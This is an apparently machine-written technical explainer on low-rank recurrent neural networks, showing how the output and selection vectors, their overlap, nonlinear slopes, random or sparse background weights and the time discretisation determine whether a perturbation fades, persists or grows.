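# Low-rank weights in trained recurrent networks and what they predict about how perturbations spread

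## Recurrent networks, low-rank weights and kinds of perturbation

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units connected in loops, so activity at one moment helps determine activity at the next. Neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits, and engineers use them to process speech, text and other sequences. Training a network means adjusting the strengths of its connections until it performs a task. The recurrent weight matrix is a square table of these strengths, with one row and one column for each unit. In many trained networks, a few patterns dominate this matrix. A matrix made up of only a few patterns has low rank.

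In a low-rank recurrent network, the recurrent input depends on activity along only a few directions and feeds back along a few others. In theory, the weights alone are therefore enough to predict which perturbations will last or grow and which will fade. It is much less clear how well this theory holds in trained networks or in brains.

### The network equation

Take a network of N units. Each unit i carries a number xᵢ, roughly the total input it is receiving, and the list of all N numbers is the state vector x, a single point in a space with N axes. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, start from the most general law for such a system, dx/dt = f(x, u): the state changes at a rate that depends on the state itself and on an external input u. Most work on low-rank networks uses one particular f:

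τ dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x) + I(t)

The function φ turns each unit's input into an activity level, or "rate". It is often the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that has slope 1 near zero and flattens out for large inputs. J is the recurrent weight matrix, and its entry Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. I(t) is the external input. The term −x is a leak. With no connections and no input, it shrinks any disturbance to about 37% of its size in a time τ, the unit time constant. For example, DePasquale, Cueva and colleagues (2018), in *full-FORCE*, set τ to 10 milliseconds. The network's output is a weighted sum of the rates, z = w·φ(x), with one readout weight per unit.

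A computer advances the state in steps. For a step of length Δt, write a = Δt/τ, and the equation becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)xₜ + a[Wφ(xₜ) + Iₜ]

where W is the name of the recurrent weight matrix in discrete time. With τ at 10 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, a is 0.1, and an isolated unit keeps 90% of a disturbance from one step to the next. Setting a to 1 removes the leak and leaves xₜ₊₁ = Wφ(xₜ) + Iₜ, which is the plain recurrent network of machine learning. There an isolated unit forgets everything in a single step, so anything that survives longer has survived by passing through W.

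### Rank, in a network of three units

Here is a recurrent weight matrix for three units:

```
       0.5    1   −1
J  =   1      2   −2
       1      2   −2
```

The second and third rows are both twice the first, and every column is a multiple of (1, 2, 2). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows or, equivalently, columns, so this matrix has rank one. It is an outer product, a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers: J = m nᵀ/N, with m = (1, 2, 2), n = (1.5, 3, −3) and N = 3. For example, the entry in the second row and third column is 2 × (−3)/3 = −2.

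Written this way, J acts on a pattern of rates r in two steps. The network computes one number, n·r/N, then sends every unit that number multiplied by the unit's entry in m. For the rates (1, 1, 1) the number is 0.5, and the units receive (0.5, 1, 1). For the rates (0, 1, 1) the number is zero, so the units receive nothing, even though two of the three are active. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, therefore call m the output vector and n the input-selection vector, here shortened to selection vector. An older usage reserves "selection vector" for an eigenvector of the network's dynamics near a line of resting states. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, describe each pair of m and n as a feedback loop, in which n maps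 the activity at one time step to a single hidden variable and m feeds that variable back at the next.

The overlap between n and m, λ = n·m/N, determines how strongly the loop feeds back on itself. In the example, λ = (1.5 + 6 − 6)/3 = 0.5, so rates in the pattern m come back as the same pattern at half strength. Doubling m and halving n changes neither J nor λ.

A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such terms, each with its own output vector and selection vector. Their overlaps form an R-by-R matrix, whose entries measure how strongly each selection vector responds to activity along each output vector. This small matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full N-by-N one. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact, which makes a network of thousands of units much easier to analyse when R is small.

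The standard way to split a trained network's weight matrix into m and n is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of terms s u vᵀ. The vectors u have length one and are orthogonal to each other, and the same holds for the vectors v. The singular values s are positive or zero and come in decreasing order, and the rank is the number of them above zero. The three-unit matrix has just one, s = 4.5, with u = (1, 2, 2)/3 and v = (1, 2, −2)/3. So rates along v come out 4.5 times as long, while rates along m come back at half strength. The singular value measures how much the matrix amplifies the input it amplifies most, and the overlap measures how much of the matrix's output returns when it is fed back in. The two can differ by any factor, and the overlap determines which activity lasts.

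Changing a single weight can change a matrix's exact rank. Deleting the connection from unit 3 to itself, one of the nine entries, changes the singular values to about 3.8, 1.3 and 0, so the rank becomes two. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, removed connections at random from large low-rank networks, which makes the matrix formally full-rank, and found that its eigenvalues split into a continuous mass and a few isolated outliers. People therefore use "low-rank" loosely for matrices whose singular values fall off fast, and use several measures of effective rank to quantify how fast. Using one of these measures, Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the wiring of 18,028 neurons in the central brain of a fruit fly had an effective rank of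 0.18 times the number of neurons, compared with 0.5 for independent random weights. The wiring is much more concentrated than chance, but its effective rank is still more than 3,000, compared with two or three in the textbook theory.

### Low-rank weights are not low-dimensional activity

The dimension of a network's activity is, loosely, the number of directions in which its state varies appreciably. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. Low-rank weights keep activity low-dimensional if the input arrives along only a few fixed patterns, but low-dimensional activity does not imply low-rank weights. Beiran and colleagues show that when a network of rank R receives input along K fixed patterns, its activity stays within the span of the output vectors and the input patterns, which has at most R + K dimensions.

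Low-dimensional recordings are not, on their own, evidence of low-rank weights. Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2022), in *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*, analysed networks with independent random weights, which are about as far from low rank as a matrix can get. However strong the weights, the effective dimension of the activity stays below about 6% of the number of units when measured from the inputs x, and below 12.6% when measured from the rates. Short recordings lower the measured dimension further. A reaching movement lasts about a second and cortical activity stays correlated with itself for about a tenth of that, which leaves about ten independent samples however many neurons are recorded. When Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) allowed for this in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, random networks reproduced the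 dimension of recordings from primate motor cortex.

Trained networks show the same gap between low-dimensional activity and high-rank weights. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained simulated agents to find a reward on a track by keeping count of their own movement. Two principal components of the activity were enough to decode the agent's position, but the weights were full-rank. A network rebuilt from the five strongest terms of the singular value decomposition still earned more than 75% of the rewards, but earning more than 99% took at least 224 terms. Components with little variance could also matter to the task. The sixth principal component carried 4.1% of the variance, yet holding it fixed cut performance by 93% on trials without a landmark.

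A network with low-rank weights can still have high-dimensional activity if its input is high-dimensional. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, simulated a network whose weights combined one dominant rank-one term with a weak random background, and gave every unit its own independent, slowly varying noise. The response spread over nearly as many directions as the noise did. The leak and input terms act on each unit separately, whatever J is, so even a rank-one network can respond along all N axes if its input drives it along all of them. The bound of R + K dimensions still holds, but K is now as large as N.

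### Four ways to disturb a network

The mildest intervention is a state perturbation, which adds a vector δ to the network's state at one instant and then lets the network run on its own. Vyas and colleagues compare this to bumping a pendulum with a finger, which changes its position and speed but not the law governing its motion. A sustained input continues to act on the network and can move it to a different resting state. Silencing holds a chosen group of units at zero, or at some other fixed value, while the rest keep running. A weight change alters J itself. Spreading means something slightly different for each of these interventions.

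| Intervention | Change to the equation | Persistence in time | Reach to other units | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State perturbation | x jumps to x + δ once | How long the disturbed run differs from an undisturbed one, compared with τ | Movement in units where δ is zero | Change in z after the jump |
| Sustained input | I(t) gains a constant term | Whether the shift levels off, and whether it outlasts the input | Shift in units that receive none of the input | Size of the lasting change in z |
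| Silencing | The chosen units stop following the equation | Whether the others return to normal after release | Change in the units still running | Loss or bias in task performance |
| Change of weights | J becomes J + ΔJ | As long as the new weights stay | Change in units whose incoming weights are the same as before | Loss or bias in task performance |

A perturbation's persistence, its reach and its effect on the output do not always go together, as the three-unit network shows. If the network is at rest at zero and units 2 and 3 receive the same small push, the push has no component along the selection vector, so it does not reach unit 1 and decays with the unit time constant. If unit 1 is pushed instead, the loop spreads the disturbance to all three units. But if the readout weights are (0, 1, −1), the equal changes in units 2 and 3 cancel and the output does not change. Ostojic and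 Fusi call such directions output-null. A claim that a perturbation "has no effect" is therefore nearly meaningless unless we know which of these effects was measured.

Silencing a unit removes its term from the sum that makes up the overlap. If that term is negative, removing it raises λ. In the example, silencing unit 3 raises λ from 0.5 to (1.5 + 6)/3 = 2.5, so the loop now returns more than it receives.

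Hawes and Nolan carried out several of these interventions on the same kind of network. Holding the first two principal components at values that belong to the reward zone made the agent stop everywhere on the track, and holding them at values for places far from it made the agent stop nowhere. (This resembles silencing, applied to directions in state space instead of units.) Raising all recurrent weights by a tenth reduced the reward to 12.8%. Their most informative result for low-rank prediction came from changing the speed signal for one time step. The full network's internal estimate of location was wrong for that step and correct again on the next. When they cut the weights to the two strongest terms just before the correction, the estimate did not recover. A prediction based on those two terms would therefore have wrongly suggested a lasting error. The task is demanding and rewards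 precision under changing speeds, so low-rank predictions may well be more accurate for simpler tasks.

### Where the low-rank idea came from

Several lines of work arrived at low-rank weights before there was a general theory of them. John Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) described a network that recovers a whole stored memory from a large enough part of it. Its weight matrix has one rank-one term per memory, with the stored pattern as both output vector and selection vector.

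Around 2004, researchers on echo-state networks instead left the random recurrent connections fixed, trained only the readout weights w, and fed the output back into the network through a fixed vector u. Since the output is w·φ(x), this feedback is equivalent to replacing J with J + u wᵀ, as DePasquale and colleagues point out. FORCE learning later made this an effective way to train. Training adds a rank-one term, with u as output vector and w as selection vector up to a factor of N. *Supervised learning in spiking neural networks with FORCE training* notes that the full matrix stays high-rank, because it still includes the random part.

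Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic drew these cases together in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017, in print 2018). They studied weights that are the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank one, and showed that the average activity of large networks can be worked out from the geometry of a few vectors: the output vectors, the selection vectors and the input patterns. If m and n overlap enough, the network can hold either of two opposite patterns along m without any input. A network whose m and n are at right angles stays quiet until it receives an input that overlaps with n. They also used this geometry to design networks by hand, without training. To make a network respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B, they set n equal to the input pattern of A and m equal to the readout weights.

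That property is attractive for anyone who wants to intervene on a trained model. Perturbations can be tested by running the model, but the possibilities multiply quickly. A network of 100 units has 4,950 pairs to silence and about 17 trillion groups of ten, even before considering the size or timing of a perturbation. In a brain circuit, each trial requires an experiment. Recordings of ordinary activity are a poor substitute because they cover only the states the network visits when undisturbed, and DePasquale and colleagues argue that the fluctuations hardest to stabilise lie in directions that carry very little of the ordinary variance. Hawes and Nolan could shift where an agent stopped by manipulating fewer than 2% of the units when they chose units by their measured effect on behaviour, but they needed larger groups when they chose units by their contribution to the main principal components.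 A calculation from the weights, if it can be trusted, would find such units without testing them all.

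## How to calculate what a low-rank network does to a perturbation

An exact formula gives the effect of a state perturbation in a rank-one network of linear units. Higher rank, nonlinear units, random background weights and missing connections each change this effect in ways that theory can mostly account for.

### The linear rank-one case

Take units whose rate equals their input, φ(x) = x, with weights J = m nᵀ/N. Run the network twice, once undisturbed and once with a vector δx(0) added to the state at time zero. Both runs receive the same external input, so it drops out of the difference δx between them:

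τ dδx/dt = −δx + m (n·δx)/N

The recurrent term depends on the perturbation only through one number, the reading a = n·δx/N. Taking the product of both sides with n and dividing by N gives an equation for the reading alone, because n·m/N is the overlap λ:

τ da/dt = −a + λa, so a(t) = a₀ e^(−(1−λ)t/τ), with a₀ = n·δx(0)/N

Each unit leaks at its usual rate while receiving a known drive, a(t) times its entry in m. Adding up that drive over time gives the full answer:

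δx(t) = e^(−t/τ) δx(0) + m a₀ e^(−t/τ) (e^(λt/τ) − 1)/λ

The first term is how the perturbation would evolve without any connections, and the second is what the connections add. (At λ = 0 the fraction becomes t/τ.) If n is orthogonal to the perturbation, a₀ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the perturbation decays with the unit time constant, however strong the weights are.

The formula also covers very short inputs. In *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018) point out that a brief pulse along some pattern is equivalent to starting the network from that pattern. For weights of any rank, they write the later state as exp((J − 1)t/τ), normally a full N-by-N matrix for every value of t, applied to the starting state. With rank-one weights, applying J twice is the same as applying it once and multiplying by λ, so the exponential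 reduces to the formula above.

Rearranging the terms shows which part lasts:

δx(t) = e^(−t/τ) [δx(0) − (a₀/λ) m] + (a₀/λ) m e^(−(1−λ)t/τ)

The vector in square brackets is orthogonal to n, so recurrent feedback does not affect it, and it decays with time constant τ. The rest points along m, and feedback changes its time constant to τ/(1 − λ). With τ = 10 ms and λ = 0.9, the two time constants are 10 ms and 100 ms. The table shows three perturbations of a network with these values.

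| Time after the push | Unread push: share remaining | Push along m: share remaining | Push orthogonal to m with a₀ = 1: activity along m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 ms | 37% | 90% | 0.60 m |
| 25 ms | 8% | 78% | 0.77 m |
| 50 ms | 0.7% | 61% | 0.67 m |
| 100 ms | 0.005% | 37% | 0.41 m |

The time constant becomes very sensitive to the overlap as λ approaches 1. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the time constant to 200 ms, and at 0.99 it is one second. At exactly 1 the perturbation never fades, and above 1 it grows. A small error in the weights can therefore cause a large error in the predicted duration, even if we correctly predict which perturbations last.

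In a large network, most perturbations give a very small reading. If the entries of n and of the push are independent random numbers of typical size 1, the reading is typically about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. A push of size d to unit j alone gives a reading of nⱼd/N, so a disturbance enters the loop most easily through the units with the largest entries in n.

### Orthogonal to the selection vector, not to the output vector

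It is tempting to say that a perturbation "orthogonal to the low-rank structure" will fade quickly. But the structure consists of two vectors, and only one of them matters here. In the three-unit network with m = (1, 2, 2), n = (1.5, 3, −3) and λ = 0.5, the unread push (0, 1, 1) lies within 20 degrees of the output vector m. The push (0, 1, −1) is exactly orthogonal to m but has a reading of 2. After 1.4τ it has turned into (1, 2.25, 1.75), which is more than twice as long as the original push and points mostly along m. (Such transient growth can happen even in a stable network.)

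The phrase "aligned to the low-rank structure of a network" is clear when m and n point along the same line. Wan and Rosenbaum use it for a network whose illustrative weight matrix is normal, so the two directions coincide. Their network suppresses such inputs, as a strongly negative overlap does. In trained networks the two directions usually differ, so the phrase is ambiguous.

Ger and Barak (2026) show in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* that four overlaps fix the relation between input and output in a linear rank-one network that starts at rest: those of the readout weights with the input pattern and with m, and those of n with the input pattern and with m. The overlap between the input pattern and m does not affect this relation. They built two networks that differed in this overlap and in other hidden quantities, and the outputs were identical, even with noise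 added to the input, until training resumed. The overlap between the input pattern and m does affect the length of the disturbed state vector, because what remains of the push and the new activity along m may add up or partly cancel.

### Higher rank

A network of rank R has R selection vectors and takes R readings, aᵣ = n⁽ʳ⁾·δx/N. Collect them in a vector a, and call the overlap matrix Λ, with entries Λᵣₛ = n⁽ʳ⁾·m⁽ˢ⁾/N. The same steps as before give

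τ da/dt = (Λ − 1)a

δx(t) = e^(−t/τ) [δx(0) + M Λ⁻¹ (e^(Λt/τ) − 1) a(0)]

where M has the output vectors as its columns and 1 stands for the identity matrix. If Λ has no inverse, the series t/τ + Λ(t/τ)²/2 + Λ²(t/τ)³/6 + … replaces Λ⁻¹(e^(Λt/τ) − 1).

To have no effect through the recurrent connections, a perturbation must now be orthogonal to all R selection vectors. A rank-three network of 1,000 units still has 997 independent directions that meet this condition.

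An eigenvalue of Λ is the factor by which Λ rescales a pattern whose shape it preserves. Each eigenvalue λᵢ contributes a component that decays with time constant τ/(1 − Re λᵢ), where Re is the real part. Complex eigenvalues add rotation. *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure* (Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic, 2023) studies overlap matrices with equal diagonal entries σ and off-diagonal entries −ω and ω, whose eigenvalues are σ ± iω. With σ = 0.9, ω = 0.8 and τ = 10 ms, a perturbation would circle between the two output vectors every 79 ms while shrinking with a time constant of 100 ms.

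The off-diagonal entries also let one loop pass a disturbance to another. Suppose n⁽²⁾ has an overlap of 5 with m⁽¹⁾ and every other overlap is zero. A perturbation with a reading of 1 along n⁽¹⁾ and none along n⁽²⁾ then produces activity along m⁽¹⁾ that peaks at 0.37, followed by activity along m⁽²⁾ that peaks at 1.35 after 2τ. The eigenvalues don't show this growth. Both are zero, which would suggest that nothing outlives the unit time constant by much. Ahmadian, Fumarola and Miller (2013), in *Properties of networks with partially structured and partially random connectivity*, describe such arrangements as hidden feedforward chains and warn that eigenvalues alone do not determine the dynamics of non-normal matrices. Calculating δx(t) itself is therefore safer than relying only on the time constants.

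For rank two and above, the individual loops depend partly on which output and selection vectors we use to write J. Mixing the output vectors with each other and undoing the mixture in the selection vectors leaves J unchanged. This changes the entries of Λ, but not its eigenvalues or the set of unread directions.

### Nonlinear units change what the network reads

When φ is nonlinear, a small change δxᵢ in a unit's input changes its rate by φ′(xᵢ)δxᵢ, where φ′(xᵢ) is the slope of φ at the current input. Near a resting state x*, the linear formulas still hold if ñ replaces n, where ñᵢ = nᵢφ′(xᵢ*), and the output vector stays the same. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic write this as a stability matrix in which unit j's slope multiplies column j of the weights. Saturated units have slopes near zero, so changes in their inputs add almost nothing to the projection onto ñ.

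A direction that is unread in one state may therefore be read in another, even though the weights are the same. In the three-unit network at rest at zero, every slope of the hyperbolic tangent is 1 and the push (0, 1, 1) has a reading of zero. If a steady input holds unit 3 at 0.48 and the other two at zero, the slope of unit 3 falls to 0.8, so ñ = (1.5, 3, −2.4) and the same push has a reading of 0.2. The overlap also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so with τ = 10 ms the loop's time constant increases from 20 to 100 ms.

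Saturation can also make a perturbation fade sooner. Take identical units with every entry of m equal to 1 and every entry of n equal to 1.5. At zero, a disturbance along m grows, because λ = 1.5. The network leaves zero and settles with all inputs at 1.29 or all at −1.29, where the slope is only 0.26. The overlap there is 0.39, and disturbances along m fade with a time constant of 1.65τ. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly predict runaway growth there.

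Beiran and colleagues show how this works in networks with several populations of units. The total overlap is an average over populations, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel. If two equal halves of a network have overlaps of 2 and −2, the total is zero. When an input saturates the second half until its slopes are 0.6, the total rises to 0.4, creating a loop that was absent at rest.

Calculating how a perturbation around a resting state evolves requires each unit's own slope. In large networks with Gaussian vectors, the theory replaces these slopes with an average for each population, which works for finding the resting states but not for this calculation. In the simplest rank-one case, with one population and vectors of zero mean, perturbations fade at every non-zero resting state. But the overlap times the average slope equals exactly 1 there, which would mean that they never fade.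 The error arises because the units with the largest entries in m are also the most saturated, and the average gives them too much weight.

Some networks have directions along which a perturbation persists. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic examined rank-two networks whose overlap matrix has two equal eigenvalues and no off-diagonal entries. If the overlap is strong enough, the resting states form a ring in the plane of the two output vectors. A push away from the ring fades, while a push along it leaves the network in a new resting state. This is exactly true only in an infinitely large network, and in their simulations the state drifted slowly along the ring towards one of a few stable points.

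Using slopes assumes that the perturbation is small. In the three-unit network at zero, the push (2, −1, 0) is orthogonal to n, so the slopes predict a reading of zero. But the hyperbolic tangent compresses the 2 more than the 1, and the actual reading is −0.28. For a push one-tenth as large, it is −0.001. If the undisturbed state is moving, the slopes change too, and the reading stays at zero only as long as the perturbation is orthogonal to the reweighted selection vector at each later moment.

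### Adding random weights

Trained networks usually start from random weights, and much of that randomness survives training. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic model this as J = gχ + m nᵀ/N, where the entries of χ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/N, and g is the strength of the random part. Near the zero state of a large network, the bulk of the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius g around zero, with one outlier at λ. The state is stable if both g and λ are below 1. If λ crosses 1 first, activity grows along roughly one direction, close to m, whereas if g crosses first, many random directions become unstable at once.

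The random part also changes the fate of an unread perturbation. The random weights turn it into new patterns, which the leak then has to remove as well, so it no longer decays with time constant exactly τ. In a large linear network, each further pass through χ gives a pattern nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones, so their squared lengths add up. The expected squared length, as a share of the original, is

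e^(−2t/τ) [1 + (gt/τ)² + (gt/τ)⁴/(2!)² + (gt/τ)⁶/(3!)² + …]

With τ = 10 ms and g = 0.8, about 14% of the perturbation's length remains after 50 ms, compared with 0.7% when g = 0. Ahmadian and colleagues derive more general formulas for random weights added to any fixed structure.

This is consistent with Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's account of transients, in which activity along the input pattern relaxes with the unit time constant and only activity along m relaxes more slowly. Their equations describe an average over many draws of the random weights. Any one network has extra activity, but its direction differs for each draw, so it cancels in the average. The equations can therefore accurately predict how long a perturbation affects a particular readout while greatly underestimating the total disturbance.

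At a nonzero resting state, the slopes shrink the bulk's radius to g times the root-mean-square slope. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that the outlier differed significantly from the eigenvalue of the reweighted rank-one part, because the slopes depend on the particular random weights that helped produce the resting state. When they shuffled the random weights, the difference disappeared. If the full weight matrix is available, it is therefore better to compute the outlier from the full stability matrix.

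### When the random part is correlated with the structure

The simple picture assumes that χ has nothing to do with m and n. Training typically breaks this assumption, because it builds the structured part on top of random weights that are already there. Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, measure the correlation with a series of overlaps, θₖ = n·(gχ)ᵏm/N. The first, θ₀, is the ordinary overlap. The next, θ₁, measures how strongly n responds to activity that leaves along m and passes once through the random weights. The outliers around the zero state satisfy

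λ = θ₀ + θ₁/λ + θ₂/λ² + …

If only θ₀ and θ₁ are non-zero, the solutions are λ = θ₀/2 ± √(θ₀²/4 + θ₁). With θ₀ = 0.5 and θ₁ = 0.36, one solution is 0.9, so a perturbation along the corresponding pattern lasts 100 ms, whereas the ordinary overlap θ₀ alone would give 20 ms. The other solution is −0.4, which is an outlier only if the radius of the bulk is less than 0.4. A sufficiently negative θ₁ gives a pair of complex outliers, so a rank-one structure can produce oscillations that would otherwise require rank two.

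Correlation also changes which perturbations are unread. The network may read a push orthogonal to n after the random weights have transformed it. The vector to test against is the left eigenvector of the full matrix, which is proportional to

ℓ = n + (gχ)ᵀn/λ + ((gχ)ᵀ)²n/λ² + …

Its product with the perturbation decays as a single exponential with time constant τ/(1 − λ). In a large network, the terms after the first contribute very little if the perturbation is chosen independently of χ. They may contribute more if the perturbation comes from the network's own activity or from a search through its units, because it can then depend on χ.

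The structured part can also be weak. Schuessler and colleagues calculate that the smallest rank-one term that can produce an outlier at λ has size √(λ² − g²). For an outlier at 0.9, the term must have size 0.9 without random weights, but only 0.41 with random weights at g = 0.8. A small trained component can therefore combine with the random weights to control which activity lasts.

For Gaussian vectors, the eigenvalues at zero also predict what happens to perturbations at distant resting states. Each real outlier λᵢ above 1 has a pair of resting states, where every other outlier λⱼ takes the value λⱼ/λᵢ. Suppose the outliers are 2 and 1.5. At the states belonging to 2, the ratio is 0.75 and the corresponding perturbation fades with time constant 4τ, whereas at the states belonging to 1.5, the ratio is 1.33 and a perturbation pushes the network away. Only the states belonging to the largest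 outlier can be stable. This result probably does not carry over to many trained networks. Schuessler and colleagues cite an analysis of echo-state networks with non-Gaussian vectors in which several resting states were stable at once.

### What chaos does to the prediction

In a chaotic network, the difference between two almost identical starting states grows exponentially until saturation limits it. The random weights amplify almost any perturbation, including those orthogonal to the selection vector. With no structure and no input, the network is chaotic when g exceeds 1. Structured activity can delay chaos by saturating units, so its onset depends on whether the bulk, calculated with the reduced slopes at the current state, reaches 1. *Cell-type-specific modularity in E/I networks shapes dynamical regimes and computational capabilities* (2026) states a related condition for networks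 of excitatory and inhibitory modules, where chaos requires the bulk to cross the threshold before an isolated eigenvalue does.

When the structured and random parts are of comparable strength, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic find chaotic states in which individual units fluctuate irregularly but the average activity still has a predictable component along m. The theory can still predict that average and which of two opposite states the network is in, but not how one run will differ from another after a small push.

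### Missing connections and spiking units

Real neurons connect to only a fraction of their neighbours. For a rank-one network that has lost a random share s of its connections, Herbert and Ostojic calculate that the outlier is at (1 − s)λ and the bulk has radius σ²√(s(1 − s)/N), where σ² is the variance of the entries of m and of n. One of their examples has 300 units, σ² = 16 and λ = 1.44. Removing half the connections moves the outlier to 0.72 and gives the bulk a radius of 0.46, so a perturbation that would have grown now decays with a time constant of about 3.6τ.

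The bulk appears because each unit now receives activity through its own subset of connections. A perturbation orthogonal to the full n is generally not orthogonal to the part of n that remains in any one unit's connections, so some of it enters the recurrent activity. In large networks with weights of order 1/N, these contributions are small and mostly average out.

In Herbert and Ostojic's simulations, sparse networks had the same types of activity as dense ones with a random part: decaying, structured and chaotic. A network with 90% of its connections missing could still detect whether a noisy stimulus was above a threshold. Performance hardly changed if they kept the outlier fixed while removing connections, but if they let it shrink, the network began to respond to stimuli below the threshold. Responses to input were more fragile, because removing connections gradually reduced the activity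 along m to zero, whereas adding random weights left it intact. A prediction for a sparse network therefore needs the outlier and readings of the sparse matrix, not those of the dense matrix it was made from.

Cimeša and colleagues tested the geometry in networks of 12,500 spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses instead of continuous rates. They added a rank-one term to a sparse background of excitatory and inhibitory connections and switched on a steady input. As the rate theory predicts, inputs orthogonal to n produced activity only along the input pattern, while inputs that overlapped with n also produced activity along m. The result held when neurons fired in partial synchrony or almost regularly, and when they removed connections from the rank-one term so that each neuron was purely excitatory or inhibitory.

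This is good evidence about where activity goes, but much weaker evidence about how long a brief perturbation lasts. The agreement required averaging spikes over more than about 10 ms; at shorter timescales, fluctuations shared by the whole network dominated. Most of the analyses averaged over 100 ms, which would blur most of the difference between a perturbation that lasts 10 ms and one that lasts 100 ms.

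### Discrete time

For a network that advances in steps, let α = Δt/τ be the leak per step, since a now stands for the reading. With linear units, the reading changes by a factor of 1 − α + αλ at each step, and after k steps

δxₖ = (1 − α)ᵏ δx₀ + m a₀ [(1 − α + αλ)ᵏ − (1 − α)ᵏ]/λ

An unread perturbation shrinks by a factor of 1 − α per step, as in an isolated unit. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the part in the loop keeps 99% of its size from one step to the next. In a network with no carry-over, α = 1, an unread perturbation vanishes after one step and any other becomes m a₀λᵏ⁻¹. (In networks with gates, the carry-over itself depends on the state and the input.)

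In continuous time, a negative overlap such as λ = −1.5 makes the disturbance in the loop fade faster, but with α = 1 the same overlap makes it change sign and grow by half at every step.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on where φ appears in the equation. Many machine-learning implementations store the rates h = φ(x) as the state, so that hₜ₊₁ = φ(Whₜ + Iₜ). The slopes then reweight the output vector instead of the selection vector. A perturbation of h that is orthogonal to n leaves Wh exactly unchanged, so it disappears after one step, regardless of its size or the network's state.

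### The calculation, step by step

The steps below assume access to the full weights of a continuous-time network with an undisturbed state close to rest.

1. Run the undisturbed network to the moment of the perturbation, and record the state x* and the slope φ′(xᵢ*) of every unit.
2. Multiply each column of J by the slope of the corresponding unit. Call the result S.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of S. If any has a real part above 1, the state is unstable and some small perturbations will grow. Note which eigenvalues stand clear of the bulk, and how large the bulk is.
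4. Split J into output and selection vectors, and multiply each selection vector entry by entry by the slopes. If there is a substantial random part, use the right and left eigenvectors of S that belong to the outliers instead, scaled so that each matching pair has a product of N.
5. Take the product of each selection vector, or left eigenvector, with δx(0) and divide by N. If all the results are close to zero, predict decay with time constant τ when there is no random part, and somewhat slower decay when there is one.
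6. Otherwise, compute the overlap matrix from the output vectors and the reweighted selection vectors, and insert it in the rank-R formula for δx(t). With eigenvectors, each reading times its right eigenvector gives a component that decays with time constant τ/(1 − Re λᵢ).
7. For the effect on the output, add up wᵢφ′(xᵢ*)δxᵢ(t) over all units.
8. Compare the result with exp((S − 1)t/τ)δx(0), which uses the full matrix. A mismatch here comes from the low-rank approximation.
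9. Run the network with the perturbation, then again with one half the size. If the response does not halve, the perturbation is too large for the slopes at x*. If the undisturbed state moves appreciably while the perturbation lasts, recompute the slopes at each time step and apply the resulting matrices one after another.

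## When the strongest weight directions suppress or briefly amplify a perturbation

A perturbation aligned with the strongest weight directions spreads furthest in a feedforward network, where activity passes through the weights once. In a recurrent network, activity feeds back through the weights, so strong weights can cancel the perturbation or briefly amplify it before it fades.

The outcome depends largely on the angle between the output vector m and the selection vector n. For rank-one weights, the singular value is s = ‖m‖‖n‖/N, and the overlap λ is s times the cosine of that angle. A stable network needs λ below 1. If s is 10, the cosine must be below 0.1, so m and n must be more than 84 degrees apart. When a stable network has a strong rank-one component, m therefore cannot point in nearly the same direction as n, because activity would grow without limit. Either m points away from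 n and the feedback is negative, or the two are nearly at right angles and the feedback is weak.

### Steady input to a symmetric network

Wan and Rosenbaum mostly studied inputs that last, not brief pushes. If a constant input b reaches a linear network, the state settles where the leak balances everything coming in, at x = (1 − J)⁻¹b. (They write this as (I − W)⁻¹x, with x for the input.) For rank-one weights it works out to

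x = b + m (n·b/N)/(1 − λ)

Their first simulated network had a rank-one part of strength −10 along a random direction u, plus random weights with g = 0.5. Here m and n point in opposite directions, so s = 10 and λ = −10. They compared a constant input along u with an equally strong input along another random direction, and the second evoked a response more than 11 times larger. According to the formula, the response to an input of 1 along u settles at 1/11, because the recurrent connections feed back −10/11 and cancel nearly all of the input. The rank-one part produces no feedback for an input orthogonal to n, so it doesn't reduce the response.

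Under slow, independent noise, the variance along u was more than 132 times smaller than along a random direction, close to the factor of 121 expected from an elevenfold reduction in size. The weakest principal component of the activity lay within 8 degrees of u, so a search for the dominant weight direction among the strongest activity patterns would miss it. In contrast, a feedforward network with the same weights responded most to input along u.

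Wan and Rosenbaum call this effect low-rank suppression.

### When the two vectors are at right angles

The 2026 revision of their paper adds a non-normal network, in which the output and selection vectors are orthogonal. More than 40% of the variance in its response to noise fell along a single direction, yet the network suppressed an input close to the output vector.

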